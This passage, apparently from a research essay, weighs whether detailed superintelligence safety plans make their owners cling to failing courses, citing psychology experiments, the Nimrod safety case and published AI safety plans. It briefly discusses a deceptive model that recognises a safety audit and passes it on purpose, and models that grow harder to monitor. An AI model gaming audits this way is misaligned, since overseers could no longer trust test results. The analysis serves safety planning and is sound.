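But the company shouldn't necessarily stop. Suppose it can run one more test, equally reliable and independent of the first, for $2 million. If it stops now, the team will disperse and nobody will be able to revive the project. Of the 450 projects that failed the first test, 195 (43%) would pass the second, and 147 of those (about 75%) would work. Finishing a project that passed would gain about $25 million on average. Allowing for the chance of a pass and the cost of the test, running it is worth about $9 million more than stopping.

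If the project fails again, the chance that it works drops to about 25% and the company should quit. The argument for continuing depends on the company being willing to quit at that point. If the managers had intended to carry on whatever the second test showed, the test would have been worth nothing, and their talk of gathering more evidence would have been an excuse.

The calculation doesn't include the money the company had already spent, but an outsider who saw only a failed test followed by more spending might call the decision to continue escalation. Case studies of failed projects therefore have the same problem with hindsight as accident reports.

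It also matters which step is irreversible. In the example, stopping is final and a flawed project earns nothing. Suppose that finishing a flawed project would cause $200 million of damage. Even if the project then passed the second test, finishing it would lose about $24 million on average, so the company should stop after the first failure and save the cost of another test. People who fear superintelligence think its development is more like the second case. If they are right, the usual defence of persistence justifies continuing research only where the research itself is safe, and does not justify going ahead when the evidence is mixed.

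### Which of these mechanisms need a plan

None of these mechanisms strictly requires a written plan. An executive can become responsible for a choice made in a meeting, and money spent without a plan is just as hard to write off. Staff and suppliers make a project harder to stop whether or not it has a ten-year plan.

Of the reasons organisations keep funding failing projects, closeness to completion comes nearest to requiring a detailed plan, because people must have some idea of where the end is. If a plan has twelve numbered steps, they can see when they have finished ten. Concern for reputation matters when people have committed to a project publicly. They can do that by publishing a plan, but a chief executive can make the same commitment in a speech.

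One detail of Staw's original experiment suggests writing might matter more than this. The students who chose an investment also had to write a brief justification for it. Białek and colleagues left that step out, partly because Staw's hypothesis did not mention it and partly because explaining a choice improves people's memory of it. They found no effect of responsibility.

Writing down their reasons may have helped commit Staw's students to their choice. But the Polish study also differed in language and recruitment, so comparing the two studies can't isolate the effect of writing. Staw's students also explained only why they chose an investment, not how they would carry it out, what they expected to happen along the way, or when they would stop.

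## What a specific written plan adds

Psychologists have made the comparison that is missing from the accident files and the investment exercises, though only with very small plans. They give some people a goal and others the same goal plus an if-then plan ("if X happens, I will do Y"), which psychologists call an implementation intention. Then they change the circumstances.

If-then plans usually help people reach their goals. Parks-Stamm and Gollwitzer's *Goal Implementation* cites an analysis of 94 studies with more than 8,000 participants, in which adding a plan to a goal improved people's success by 0.65 standard deviations. That puts the average planner ahead of about three-quarters of people with only a goal. Far fewer studies have examined how planners do when their plan no longer fits the situation.

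### When the planned route closes

In *Committed but Closed-Minded*, Masicampo and Baumeister (2012) had 102 students visit a series of websites and answer questions about each one. The students also had to find the year the actor Bill Murray was born, using any site they liked. Some planned to look it up when they got to IMDb, a film database. The others had the same goal but did not plan which site to use.

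Among students who had time to reach IMDb, 95.5% of the planners found the year, compared with 68.0% of the non-planners. Other students visited Wikipedia but never got to IMDb, so they could have found the answer only on Wikipedia. Of these, 36.7% of the planners succeeded, compared with 71.4% of the non-planners. The planners' success rate was less than half as high in the second group, while the non-planners' rate was about the same in both.

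Masicampo and Baumeister found that the planners had failed to notice they could use Wikipedia, and that this failure accounted statistically for their lower success. They also checked whether planners had noticed Wikipedia but felt bound by their plan to wait for IMDb, and found no sign of this. The statistical analysis is weaker evidence than the main result, because the researchers assigned the plans at random but could not control who noticed the alternative.

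The planners also may not have done anything wrong. Until the session ended, they had no reason to think IMDb would not come up, and someone who expects to reach it in a few minutes loses nothing by ignoring Wikipedia. They missed an opportunity, whereas the objection to detailed safety plans is mainly about overlooking evidence that a plan is failing. Masicampo, interviewed for Scientific American's *Concrete Plans Curb Creativity*, doubts that a narrow focus would cause such an obvious failure outside the laboratory, but thinks it often makes people spend more time and energy on a task than they need to.

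### Noticing an alternative and switching to it

Parks-Stamm, Gollwitzer and Oettingen (2007), in *Action Control by Implementation Intentions*, varied how hard the alternatives were to spot. They had 56 students listen to a fast recorded story and type the first letter of every five-letter word. Picking out these words by ear is hard, though typing a letter is easy. All the students knew that the most common five-letter words were "Laura" and "mouse", and some also formed if-then plans for those two. The planners caught an average of 21.4 of the 23 target words, compared with 19.7 for the other students, but only 10.6 of the 22 other five-letter words, compared with 12.4. Overall, the two groups did equally well.

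With another 58 students, the researchers made the words easy to spot and the response harder. These students listened for words beginning with D and typed the number of letters in each. The planners again did better on the two words they had planned for (19.8 against 16.8), but they did no worse on the others (12.4 against 11.6, a difference that could easily be chance). Apparently a plan makes people miss alternatives that are hard to see but doesn't stop them from using obvious ones. Where planning did make students miss words, the loss was about two words in 22, much smaller than in the Bill Murray experiment.

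Parks-Stamm and Gollwitzer describe a study by Jaudas, Achtziger and Gollwitzer in which some participants, unlike these students, had a bad plan. Participants had to find the shortest way through a series of mazes, and the experimenters told them that a green arrow would mark shortcuts. Some planned to press a button quickly whenever the arrow appeared, but the arrow was right only 30% of the time. When participants had to work this out for themselves, the planners were slower to give up on the arrow than people who had only the goal. The difference disappeared when the experimenters told participants explicitly that they were failing.

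Of the experiments, this one comes closest to testing how planners respond to evidence against their plan. It supports the objection's first premise, but it also suggests that the remedy can be as simple as telling people that their plan isn't working. Parks-Stamm and Gollwitzer report the direction of the result but not its size.

Planners also seem to stop when they can clearly see what they lose by continuing. *If-then planning* (Bieleke, Keller and Gollwitzer, 2021) reviews three experiments by Legrand and colleagues in which 240 students had to pick out matching cards as fast as possible. One card always appeared early, so choosing it was the quickest way to succeed, but the students found that choosing it also had unpleasant consequences. When the consequence was a burst of noise or extra key presses, planners kept choosing the card while the others gradually gave it up. When it cost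 them money, the planners' rate of choosing it fell from 72% in the first quarter of the experiment to 31% in the last, compared with a fall from 60% to 39% for students without a plan.

So planners are bad at noticing alternatives and unannounced failures, but once they are aware of one, they switch about as readily as other people. A plan's owners could therefore be in real danger of sticking with a failing plan while the evidence against it is scattered and ambiguous, and in much less danger once somebody has gathered that evidence and shown it to them. Showing people the evidence doesn't always work, since the captain at Burbank did not take in even a repeated alarm.

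People can also notice an alternative and still not use it. Häfner (2000), as described by Parks-Stamm and Gollwitzer, asked students to fill in a questionnaire at the end of a session. During the session the computer appeared to crash, and the experimenter said a technician would need about five minutes to come and fix it. That was long enough to complete the questionnaire, which was lying on the table. Of the students who had only the goal of completing it, 57% filled it in during the wait, compared with 34% of those who had planned to do it at the end. Later, 98% of the students said they had noticed the opportunity. But 38% thought the experimenter would not want them to take it, and when those students were excluded, the difference between the groups disappeared.

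Those answers came after the event and may partly be excuses. Still, the result matters for organisations, because employees working under an approved plan have much better reasons than Häfner's students to think that somebody wants them to follow it. Pointing out the alternative would not have helped these students, since they had already seen it and needed permission to take it.

Other experiments have found that planners make more mistakes in situations their plan did not cover. In one by Bieleke and others (2018), students sorted shapes on a screen, and some had formed an if-then plan for one shape. When a shape looked different from the planned one but needed the same response, the planners sorted 84% correctly and the others 91%. When it looked similar but needed a different response, the figures were 91% and 94%. A plan can thus lead people to overlook things they were not expecting,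 and to act on things that only resemble what they were expecting.

Planners may also learn less about their situation. *Instant habits versus flexible tenacity* found that if-then plans helped people learn which response to make, but made them perform worse in a later test. The paper suggests that the planners had learned less about which outcome went with which cue, and advises caution about using such plans when people do not already know what leads to what. That is worrying for anyone planning the development of superintelligence, which nobody has done before. However, planners did worse whether or not the value of the outcomes had changed, so clinging to an outdated plan doesn't fully explain the result.

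The harm may depend on people's frame of mind. Bayuk, Janiszewski and Leboeuf (2010), in *Letting Good Opportunities Pass Us By*, report four experiments in which forming a plan made people less likely to use helpful actions outside it when they were thinking concretely, about how to do something rather than why. Planning tends to encourage this way of thinking. A document that repeats the purpose of each step might do less damage than a bare list of steps, though nobody has tested this with long documents.

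### How likely the plan must be to fail

The Bill Murray figures allow a rough calculation of when a specific plan is worth having. Call the chance that the planned route is closed *b*. If the route is open, having a plan raises the success rate by 27.5 percentage points (95.5 minus 68.0). If it is closed, having a plan lowers it by 34.7 points (71.4 minus 36.7). On average, then, planning pays when

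27.5 × (1 − *b*) > 34.7 × *b*

which is true when *b* is below about 44%. With a 20% chance that the route is closed, planners would come out about 15 points ahead. With a 70% chance they would be about 16 points behind.

So a plan can do considerable harm when it fails and still be worth making, as long as it doesn't fail too often. Citing only the 36.7% leaves out half of the experiment.

The 44% threshold is a rough estimate for students looking up birth years, not an estimate for AI safety plans. It is rough because each of the four groups had only about 25 people. If the true benefit were 10 points smaller than measured and the true harm 13 points larger, the threshold would fall to about 27%. Equal errors in the other direction would raise it to about 63%. Sampling errors of this size are ordinary for such small groups.

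The calculation also treats every failure as equally bad. A student who misses the birth year loses the same amount whether or not IMDb was available. With superintelligence, following a plan whose assumptions have failed might do far more harm than lacking a plan that would have worked. If failing when the route is closed were ten times as bad as failing when it is open, planning would be worthwhile only if the chance of closure were below about 7%. Failing when the route is closed could also be the less harmful of the two, for example if the plan includes precautions that people would not take without it.

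The experimenters set *b* by deciding how many students would reach IMDb. Safety planners have to guess how likely their assumptions are to fail, and that chance will change as events unfold. They may also have months to notice a failed assumption and critics eager to point it out, whereas the students had one short session and nobody to point them to Wikipedia.

### From one sentence to a document

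An if-then plan is a single sentence about what one person will do in the next hour or so. Students in these experiments often had no part in writing their plans; Parks-Stamm and colleagues, for example, read the plans aloud to them. The experiments therefore show what happens when people hold a specific response in mind. They don't directly test the effects of writing a plan, or of having a document with hundreds of steps that most of its owners will have read once.

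The effect may not grow with the length of the plan. Bieleke and colleagues cite research suggesting that if-then plans can become less effective when people form several of them or add a plan B. If so, a long document might help its owners less than one well-rehearsed sentence, and also blind them less. A plan may also not need much detail to be useful. In one study they review, 133 office workers planned how to get more exercise. Two months later, those who planned for one general obstacle, being tempted not to exercise, did as well as those who could choose from ten specific ones.

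An organisation also has more attention available than one person does. A student who is listening for "Laura" has less attention left for other words, but a company can ask one team to carry out the plan and another to look for what the plan leaves out. Companies may not do this, or may ignore what the second team finds.

The basic finding, that planners miss alternatives, has some independent support. The shape-sorting experiments are a reasonable conceptual replication with a different task and measure. Several of the studies come from Gollwitzer and his colleagues, who developed the theory of if-then plans and have documented their benefits for decades, so they had no obvious motive to find costs. Separate work by Masicampo and Baumeister and by Bayuk and colleagues found the same kind of cost. But the samples are mostly small groups of students, and the size of the effect varies so much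 between tasks that it would be foolish to apply any one figure to a large project.

### Writing it down and defending it

Some of the narrowing may come from making a decision, whether or not anyone plans the details. Fujita, Gollwitzer and Oettingen (2007), in *Mindsets and pre-conscious open-mindedness to incidental information*, had 46 students count certain letters on a screen while irrelevant words flashed up for 0.3 seconds at a time. Some had already chosen this task over what they believed was a different one. Others thought they were still trying it out before choosing. In a surprise memory test, the students who had already chosen were worse at recognising the irrelevant words than those still deciding, even though they had no real plan, written or otherwise.

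If that result applies to AI companies, a company that has decided to build superintelligence is already less open to other information, and declining to write a plan would not reverse that. The fair comparison is therefore between committed companies with and without a detailed plan.

Writing a plan down probably does add some commitment to it. Deutsch and Gerard (1955), in *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment*, asked students to judge the lengths of lines after hearing other people give wrong answers. Students who had first written down their own judgement gave in to the group much less often, even if they knew they would throw the paper away and nobody would read it. Writing on a pad that they wiped clean after each answer had a weaker effect.

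This experiment shows that writing makes us stubborn, which is why people often cite it. But the group was wrong, so the students who stuck to what they had written were right. A written plan could similarly protect its owners from commercial pressure or a sudden change of fashion. However, the experiment gives no reason to think that people who have written something down can tell bad pressure from good evidence.

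What they write may matter more. Bobocel and Meyer (1994), in *Escalating Commitment to a Failing Course of Action*, separated making a choice from justifying it and attributed escalation more to the justifying, even when it was done privately. On that evidence, the Polish researchers who dropped the written justification from Staw's exercise may have removed what made his students escalate.

Later experiments help to explain why. Nenkov and Gollwitzer (2012), in *Pre- versus postdecisional deliberation and goal commitment*, asked people to weigh the pros and cons of pursuing a goal. Those who had not yet decided became less committed to it, while those who had already decided became more committed. This happened even when those who had decided were required to list as many cons as pros, and they were overoptimistic about how likely the pros were to come true.

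Most plans contain a good deal of justification, such as a section explaining why the chosen approach is better than the alternatives. If planners write this section after they have made up their minds, even a scrupulous list of risks might leave them more attached to the approach. They could reduce this danger by writing the case for and against while they are still undecided. Leaving the reasons out would be worse, because it would hide the plan's assumptions.

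Deutsch and Gerard's results suggest that writing a plan affects its authors even if they keep it private. Publishing it also gives them a reputation to protect, which, as the trust experiments showed, can make it advantageous to persist. But publication lets strangers find faults that the authors can't see, which is useful if the main problem is noticing faults.

### Plans in organisations

Management writers have long made a broader version of the objection. In *Managing the Unexpected* (2001), Weick and Sutcliffe argue that plans create expectations, and that people then look for evidence that fits them and overlook evidence that doesn't. They see a similar fault in contingency plans, because people who have prepared a list of responses tend to see only the problems the list covers. Plans also rest on the assumption that what worked before will work again, which doesn't help with a new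 kind of event.

This fits the laboratory results well, perhaps because Weick and Sutcliffe draw on some of the same psychology. Their evidence comes mainly from case studies. They advise people to distrust a plan while using it. The organisations they most admire, such as the crews of aircraft carriers, follow detailed procedures all day while constantly, and rather anxiously, looking for small things going wrong.

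Mintzberg is more hostile. In *The Rise and Fall of Strategic Planning* (1994) he argues that formal planning works only if the world stays the same while the planners write and then develops as they predicted. He also thinks that spelling a strategy out makes people resist changing it, and that planners tend to rearrange the categories an organisation already has instead of finding new ones. He prefers to let much of a strategy emerge from what people learn as they go, which is close to what Krier wanted from AI policy. But he still values plans as a way of telling people what to do and checking that they have done it, once somebody has worked out the strategy by other means.

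His alternative depends on being able to learn from mistakes. A company that launches a poor product can withdraw it and try again. If some mistakes with superintelligence are irreversible, developers cannot form their strategy by making those mistakes and correcting them.

The best-documented example of a safety document that failed to make people look for hazards is the safety case for the Nimrod, a British military patrol aircraft. A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for its intended use, and some AI developers now write similar documents. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, prepared the Nimrod's safety case between 2001 and 2005. In September 2006 a Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air, probably because fuel had reached a very hot pipe, and all 14 people on board died.

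The safety case was meant to find dangers like that pipe, but it missed the fire risk, which had been in the aircraft for decades. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led *The Nimrod Review* (2009), concluded that the people involved had assumed from the start that the aircraft was "safe anyway", because it had flown successfully for about thirty years. They came to treat the safety case as paperwork. When BAE Systems handed it over, about 40% of the hazards it listed were still open and about 30% were unclassified, but the company presented the work as complete.

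The Nimrod case supports the first premise less than it seems to. Everybody already believed the aircraft was safe before the document was written. The document made that belief look tested, so people with doubts had less reason to go and look at the pipe. The problem was also that the team carried out the detailed steps badly, not that they were too committed to them. If they had carried out the steps properly, they would have had a good chance of finding the hazard.

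Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but make them shorter, have the people who operate the equipment write them, and make them easy for those people to understand. He also proposed calling them "risk cases" so that nobody would start by assuming the equipment was safe. This is a sensible response to paperwork written to justify a conclusion already reached, though a new name won't help much if the people who fill in the forms still know which answer their employer wants.

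Delmar and Shane (2003), in *Does Business Planning Facilitate the Development of New Ventures?*, followed 223 new Swedish ventures for two and a half years and found that founders who planned were less likely to disband their ventures. Chwolka and Raith (2012), in *The Value of Business Planning Before Start-Up*, use a mathematical model to argue that part of the value of planning is that founders may find out the business isn't worth starting. Planning must sometimes help people give up sooner in this way, but Delmar and Shane's data on real founders do not show it.

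Planning may have improved those ventures, or founders with good prospects may have been more inclined to plan, or the planners may have kept running businesses they should have closed. To tell these explanations apart, Delmar and Shane would have needed to know which ventures were worth continuing.

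## Whether superintelligence safety plans are exposed to the effect

The founders Delmar and Shane studied could act on their own business plans. Most people who write plans for superintelligence can't, because they are writing for companies or governments that have not agreed to follow them. So it is less clear who would cling to the plan if it started to fail.

Five published documents differ widely in how much they allow for being wrong. Sam Bowman's *The Checklist* and Redwood Research's *Planning for Extreme AI Risks* address AI developers. A draft international agreement, a report on a government-run AI project, and Plan A address governments.

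### Provisions for being wrong

*The Checklist* (2024), which Bowman published while leading a safety research group at Anthropic, gives his own view of what Anthropic, or a company like it, would have to do before, during and after the arrival of AI that could replace a person in any remote job. He lists his assumptions early on, including that such AI, if possible, will probably arrive this decade. He takes his checkpoints from Anthropic's safety framework, and he wants people who did not make or carry out the plans to sign off on the biggest decisions. He also worries about stopping too readily, since a clearly unwarranted pause would be expensive and damage the company's credibility. He offers less guidance for a company whose safety research falls short. He thinks that once AI is broadly superhuman, a company that has not decisively solved the core problems is unlikely to recover from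 a major error.

The plan from Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, includes more alternatives. Joshua Clymer wrote it in 2025 for a fictional developer called Magma. Magma can build AI that is capable and trustworthy enough to take over from human safety researchers, help bring about a long, coordinated pause, or destroy itself as a leading developer. Writing these alternatives down should help, because the experiments on if-then plans suggest that planners mostly miss alternatives that are hard to see. It is less clear that Magma's managers would choose to destroy it as a leading developer.

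Plan A, as Astral Codex Ten describes it, needs the American and Chinese governments to track down an estimated 98.5% of the world's AI chips and move them into data centres that each side can inspect. The two governments would then raise a shared limit on AI capability together, and stop for some years at the level of the best human experts. During that pause, AI systems would work on alignment, the problem of getting AI to do what people intend. Around 2040, governments would hand some of their most dangerous powers to AI they had come to trust. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the plan, told Lawfare that the scenario assumes the government does what he and his colleagues recommend. Even then, he puts the risk of catastrophe at roughly 15%, according to Rodriguez and Cox's summary of an interview with him for the 80,000 Hours podcast.

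The plan also assumes that superintelligence is close. Mowshowitz accepts that people who doubt this should not want Plan A. Astral Codex Ten's author, who contributed to the plan, comes close to naming evidence that would disprove the assumption when he writes that he is wrong about everything if AI is on track to produce only a few impressive gadgets in the 2040s. But governments would not see those gadgets until they had been following the plan for a decade.

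Plan A has an alternative, Plan S, which would halt nearly all AI research for an unspecified time. Replying to a reader who wanted something even stricter, the AI Futures Project said that Plan S "might even be better than Plan A" and that the project was open to a stricter approach if the political will appeared. In this reply, the switch depends on what governments will accept, and the project doesn't name a research result that should persuade them to make it.

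*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) starts from a position close to Plan S. Its draft agreement would have the United States and China lead a coalition to stop progress towards superintelligence, for decades if necessary. The coalition would ban training runs that use more than 10<sup>24</sup> calculations, monitor those above 10<sup>22</sup>, and restrict research into better algorithms. It could change these thresholds later. Possible conditions for lifting the halt include a years-long record of solving alignment problems and a consensus that the methods would work on superintelligence.

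Those conditions describe success, and failure is harder to define, but one of the figures that Scher and colleagues cite would make a useful warning sign. Better algorithms have been cutting the computation needed for a given level of capability to about a third of the previous year's amount. If the research restrictions did nothing to slow this, after five years a developer could stay within the legal limit and train a model that would take 243 times that limit today. The coalition could decide in advance how much of this it would tolerate, but a discovery could bring a large saving with little warning. By one estimate, the transformer, the design behind current language models, brought a sevenfold saving by itself.

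Sarah Hastings-Woodhouse's *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* goes furthest in providing for a stop. It assumes that the US government has taken over the development of AGI, meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at all cognitive tasks, but takes no position on whether the government should. Technical teams would report to the project's leaders at regular intervals, each time computing power increased by a set amount, and whenever a model showed a capability on a prepared list. These capabilities would be milder than those that force a pause, so the leaders would hear about trouble early. At several checkpoints, such as before training a model or giving it access to new systems, the teams would have to present a safety case to a board and could continue only if a supermajority agreed.

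The voting rule reverses the usual default by requiring a vote to continue rather than a vote to stop. On a nine-member board, if stopping takes a simple majority, five members must vote to stop. If continuing takes two-thirds, four doubters are enough to prevent it, and an undecided board also stops. Flight crews often seem to press on because nobody has decided otherwise, so the rule addresses the right problem.

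Her recommendation on giving up altogether is much looser, and is that the leaders stay flexible. But she adds that if there is clear evidence that nobody can develop a mature science of testing AI models in a short time, that alone should lead to a pause.

### Authorship, money and publicity

The AI Futures Project spent most of a year on Plan A, which has six authors according to Axios' *First look* (2026). If writing a plan makes people attached to it, they should be very attached to this one. Their public behaviour is mixed. In *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A*, they dismiss most of Krier's criticism as unsupported assertion, but they also admit that they don't love their own proposal for a heavy tax on AI persuasion and wish they had separated description from recommendation more clearly. They subtitled the plan "The least bad plan we currently know of". This is weak evidence of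 how they would behave if a government had adopted the plan, because it is easy to be open-minded before that happens.

The authors also found that writing in detail exposed mistakes. They often had an idea they liked, then discovered that it was inconsistent with another part of the scenario and had to choose between the two. In a vaguer document, they could have kept both. This shows only that writing helps people notice contradictions within a document, which is easier than noticing that events have made an assumption outdated.

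The people who wrote Plan A would not be the ones deciding whether to continue it. An official who inherited the plan would be like the students in Staw's exercise who read that somebody else had picked the investment. If responsibility for a choice increases escalation, which is uncertain, she should be less prone to it than the plan's writers. A company may lack this separation, because the person who writes its safety plan can also be running the research it describes.

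Sunk costs are small so far. Rodriguez and Cox report that the authors give Plan A, or something like it, only a 5–20% chance of happening. If it did happen, the money would quickly become a reason not to stop. In the scenario, Americans receive a yearly dividend tied to computing power. Astral Codex Ten reports that this dividend rises from $25,000 a person in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035. If the safety research was going badly in 2036 and a regulator wanted to halt the growth of computing power, doing so would hold down every American's income, which would make stopping very unpopular.

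Officials could also have a good reason for refusing to stop. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* points out that Plan A pauses improvements in AI software from about 2030 but lets computing power grow roughly a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. If the deal then broke down, developers would have about 10,000 times as much computing power to race with. Leaving the plan therefore becomes more dangerous every year. An official who insisted in 2038 on staying in the plan might be right, but she would look just like someone escalating her commitment.

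A reviewer on LessWrong, in *plan a by ai 2040*, doubts that the danger would grow so much, because by then researchers should know more about aligning AI and might choose not to race at full speed. That is reassuring if the safety research has gone well. If it has gone badly, which is one of the main reasons anyone would want to leave the plan, the extra computing power would still be there without the extra knowledge.

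Publicity affects a treaty differently from a company's plan. A company that has announced a research strategy may keep to it to avoid embarrassment, which has no obvious benefit to anyone else. But governments sign agreements so that others can rely on them to keep their commitments. China would have little reason to admit American inspectors if the United States could abandon its side of the agreement whenever it had second thoughts. The Plan A team and Scher's group both want an agreement that survives considerable doubt, and making it easy to leave would defeat that purpose.

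### Ambiguous results

The AI Futures Project's Plan A contains an example of a disconfirming signal. In one scene, set during the deal, researchers discover how to make AI systems keep learning after release. This would be very valuable, but it would invalidate the existing safety cases, which depend on studying a model before anyone uses it. Because the plan requires companies to publish their research, people all over the world notice the problem at once. The Chinese regulators still think the discovery is fine, while the American ones find it frightening.

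The plan's system makes evidence hard to overlook, which addresses the main fault of planners in laboratory studies. The plan also shows, realistically, that experts can disagree about the same evidence, and that each side can then sincerely believe the plan is working as intended.

Some evidence about AI safety can be misleading, because a deceptive model may recognise a test and pass it on purpose. Suppose a team thinks there is a 50% chance that its model is honest. An honest model passes the audit 95% of the time, and a deceptive one that recognises the audit passes 90% of the time. After a pass, the probability that the model is honest is about 51%, so the team has learned almost nothing. But a schedule that has "pass the audit" as its next step will now show the step as complete, and people may reasonably feel they are making progress.

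This is a real problem for detailed plans. A review clause would not solve it, because the reviewers would see the same uninformative result, but a better test might. Without one, the plan's owners could write next to each milestone how likely they would be to reach it if the model were unsafe. If that probability is 90%, reaching the milestone shouldn't reassure anyone.

### Rivals and deadlines

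Rivals make it harder to stop developing AI, but they also make it harder to keep a safety plan. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused on its own, it might have only about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. A single American company has less time than that and is under constant pressure to shorten its tests or relax its conditions, so it is more likely to abandon its safety plan too soon. The objection that people will keep detailed plans too long is therefore wrong about the effect of competition.

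Inspections would relieve some of the pressure by letting each government see what the other was doing, but they might not be enough. Scher and colleagues expect that leaders who feared a covert project could weigh that risk against abandoning the agreement and building superintelligence themselves.

Time pressure varies more between plans. The Plan A team argues that under the alternatives, a developer would have at most a few months to try out ways of aligning its AIs before it had to hand that work over to them. Its staff might then have as little attention to spare as the crew of Flight 1420. The ten years in Plan A would put them under much less time pressure.

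But Plan A is also under time pressure. Astral Codex Ten gives several reasons not to take too long: arms control agreements tend to collapse, a hidden project using the missing 1.5% of chips might succeed after somewhat more than a decade, and better technology will eventually make monitoring impossible. These are good arguments, but a tired official in 2039 would also use them to justify accepting a weak safety case. The author says that if AI systems wanted until 2100 to be sure that superintelligence would be safe, people should let them have it. However, he is describing the period after the handover in 2040, and the handover is itself one of the steps that people may be unable to reverse.

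Of the three types of document, a company's internal playbook is probably the most exposed to plan continuation bias. The people who write it may also carry it out, they are short of time, and outsiders may never see the evidence. A proposal to governments carries little of this risk until somebody adopts it, when the dividend-style incentives and the difficulty of leaving begin to matter. With a safety framework that binds a company, the main danger is that the company will abandon it too easily, since its conditions cost money just when a competitor is catching up, and Anthropic, for one, has loosened its framework.

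### The programme that continues anyway

Most causes of escalation apply more to the development programme than to any safety plan. The programme has the larger budget, more of the staff, the investors and the competitors, and its leaders have staked their careers on it. These pressures remain if the leaders decline to write a safety plan. This is a reason not to apply the 44% break-even from the Bill Murray experiment directly, because the students without a plan were not already on a dangerous course.

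The people in charge know that there are risks, as statements collected by Scher and colleagues show. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong for civilisation at 10–25%. Elon Musk, who owns the AI company xAI, has indicated that he takes part because others would build superintelligence without him. Continuing at such odds might be reckless, or it might be the best choice for someone who cannot stop the others, so it isn't necessarily escalation of commitment.

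Escalation requires bad news, and what counts as bad news depends on what people were trying to achieve. A company's AI programme is doing well commercially if its models improve and customers pay for them. Suppose its engineers also find that each new model is harder to monitor than the last. Without an agreed standard for monitoring, this is an inconvenience to mention in a report. If the company has written that it will not train a larger model until it can monitor the current one, the same finding means the programme has failed a condition for continuing. Leaving out the safety plan could therefore hide the escalation without making it less likely.

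This is the best reply to the objection, but it only supports having a standard, which is not the same as having a detailed plan. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests tracking how hard it is to stop models from deceiving people or exploiting loopholes in the way developers score them. If the fixes keep working as models get larger, alignment may be fairly easy, and if they don't, it may be hard. A board could apply that standard without knowing what research the teams planned to do next year.

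But a list of standards lacks the dates that would show when a plan is late. In Plan A, AI lie detectors become reliable in 2037, in time for the handover. The LessWrong reviewer gives the hopes for lie detection about a 70% chance of being met in time. If there were still no reliable detector in 2038, anyone could see that the plan was in trouble, with two years left before the decision that depended on it. If the plan only set a standard to meet at the handover, people might not find out until then, when the pressure to go ahead would be greatest.

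### False assurance

Critics of safety plans can reasonably reply that a plan may show the owners of a programme where it is failing, but may also persuade everyone else that they have it under control. The Nimrod's safety case had this effect. A company's impressive plan for superintelligence could similarly reassure employees who might otherwise have resigned or regulators who might otherwise have intervened.

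Scher and colleagues discuss a belief that could work in this way, that a short pause will be enough because AI systems can do the alignment research. They note that AI companies have not published detailed plans for this. False assurance can therefore arise without a detailed plan, and vagueness may even contribute to it. Writing the idea out lets others see what it requires. Early systems must be able to solve very hard problems without being capable enough to be dangerous, and they must either want to help or do useful work under guard even if they don't. Scher and colleagues think it unlikely that the systems would want to help or could be made to. A company that had to defend the idea step by step would at least have to answer this objection.

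The danger is greater when the attractive steps in a plan come first. Clymer advises Magma to scale up its AI aggressively until AI is meaningfully speeding up AI research, partly so that a careful company has the most advanced systems when it matters. Investors would welcome this advice, but they would be much less pleased when Magma had to pause or destroy itself. A company that followed the plan only up to that point would have helped speed up the race, and could cite the plan as its justification. Plan A could go wrong in a similar way if governments built the data centres and then let the deal lapse.

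Scher's group proposes to introduce its agreement in stages, beginning with transparency and confidence-building measures between governments. These first steps would do little harm if nothing followed them. Anyone can test a plan this way by removing the steps that would reduce its owners' money or power and asking whether the rest is better than no plan. Magma's plan does badly on this test, even though it has more ways out than Bowman's.

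How much false assurance matters also depends on whether anyone would have stopped the programme without the plan. If a company's employees would have stayed and regulators would have done nothing, the plan only reassured people who would not have stopped the programme anyway. The critics' objection assumes that some of them would have acted, but it is difficult to establish what they would have done at a real company.

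### When AI systems do the research

Bowman, Clymer and the Plan A team all expect AI to do much of the safety research. In Plan A, AI systems do tens of billions of researcher-years of work, according to Astral Codex Ten. The AI systems may also have to judge when a line of research has failed, so it matters whether they escalate commitment as people do.

Barkett, Long and Kröger (2025), in *Getting Out of the Big-Muddy*, gave language models a two-stage investment task like Staw's in 6,500 trials. Models that acted alone, as investors or as advisers, mostly weighed costs and benefits sensibly and escalated very little. Groups of models escalated more often, in 46.2% of trials when their members had unequal rank and in 99.2% when they were equals. In another version, a model under several organisational and personal pressures at once gave the failing division about 69% of the money on average.

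Those results suggest that escalation is not a fixed trait, since the models seemed almost immune to it in some settings and almost unable to resist it in others. The settings where they did badly are the relevant ones for safety plans, because large numbers of AI researchers would presumably discuss their work with one another, and a company in a race would be under a lot of pressure that it might describe to them.

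In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind in Large Language Models*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) asked Gemma 3, GPT-4o and o1-preview a question with two possible answers, then offered advice from another model and let them answer again. When the models could see their first answer, they became more confident in it and were less willing to change it. But they also gave too much weight to advice that contradicted them. A model with both tendencies could stick to a bad research direction until someone objected, and could also drop a good one at the first objection.

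All of these models are well behind the best now available, and none had spent months on a project. Still, the second experiment suggests a remedy that human organisations don't have. Where they might replace a manager, a developer could show the evidence to a fresh copy of the model without telling it what the first copy decided. This should remove any attachment to the earlier answer, but not a preference that both copies share. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues raised the same problem about successors.

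Plan A has AI systems from different companies and countries watch one another, mainly to catch misbehaviour. They could also review one another's research, and systems with different training might have different preferences. But given how badly the groups of equals did, it would be safer to have each system judge the evidence alone before discussing it with the others.

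## Scheduled reviews

In the maze experiment, people with a misleading plan gave it up as readily as anyone else once the experimenters told them outright that they were failing. A review clause is meant to make sure that somebody tells a plan's owners when the plan is failing. The review takes place even if nobody has noticed a problem, which helps when people are absorbed in carrying out the plan.

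But a review works only if the reviewers are willing to act on the evidence. Psychologists have tested this willingness on a small scale.

### "Think it over" as a rule

In *Implementation Intentions and Disengagement from a Failing Course of Action*, Henderson, Gollwitzer and Oettingen (2007) gave 183 people in Hamburg a general knowledge test. Participants chose whether to see one, two or three questions on the screen at a time, then explained to the experimenter in writing why that strategy suited them best. The researchers intended this to make everyone reluctant to switch.

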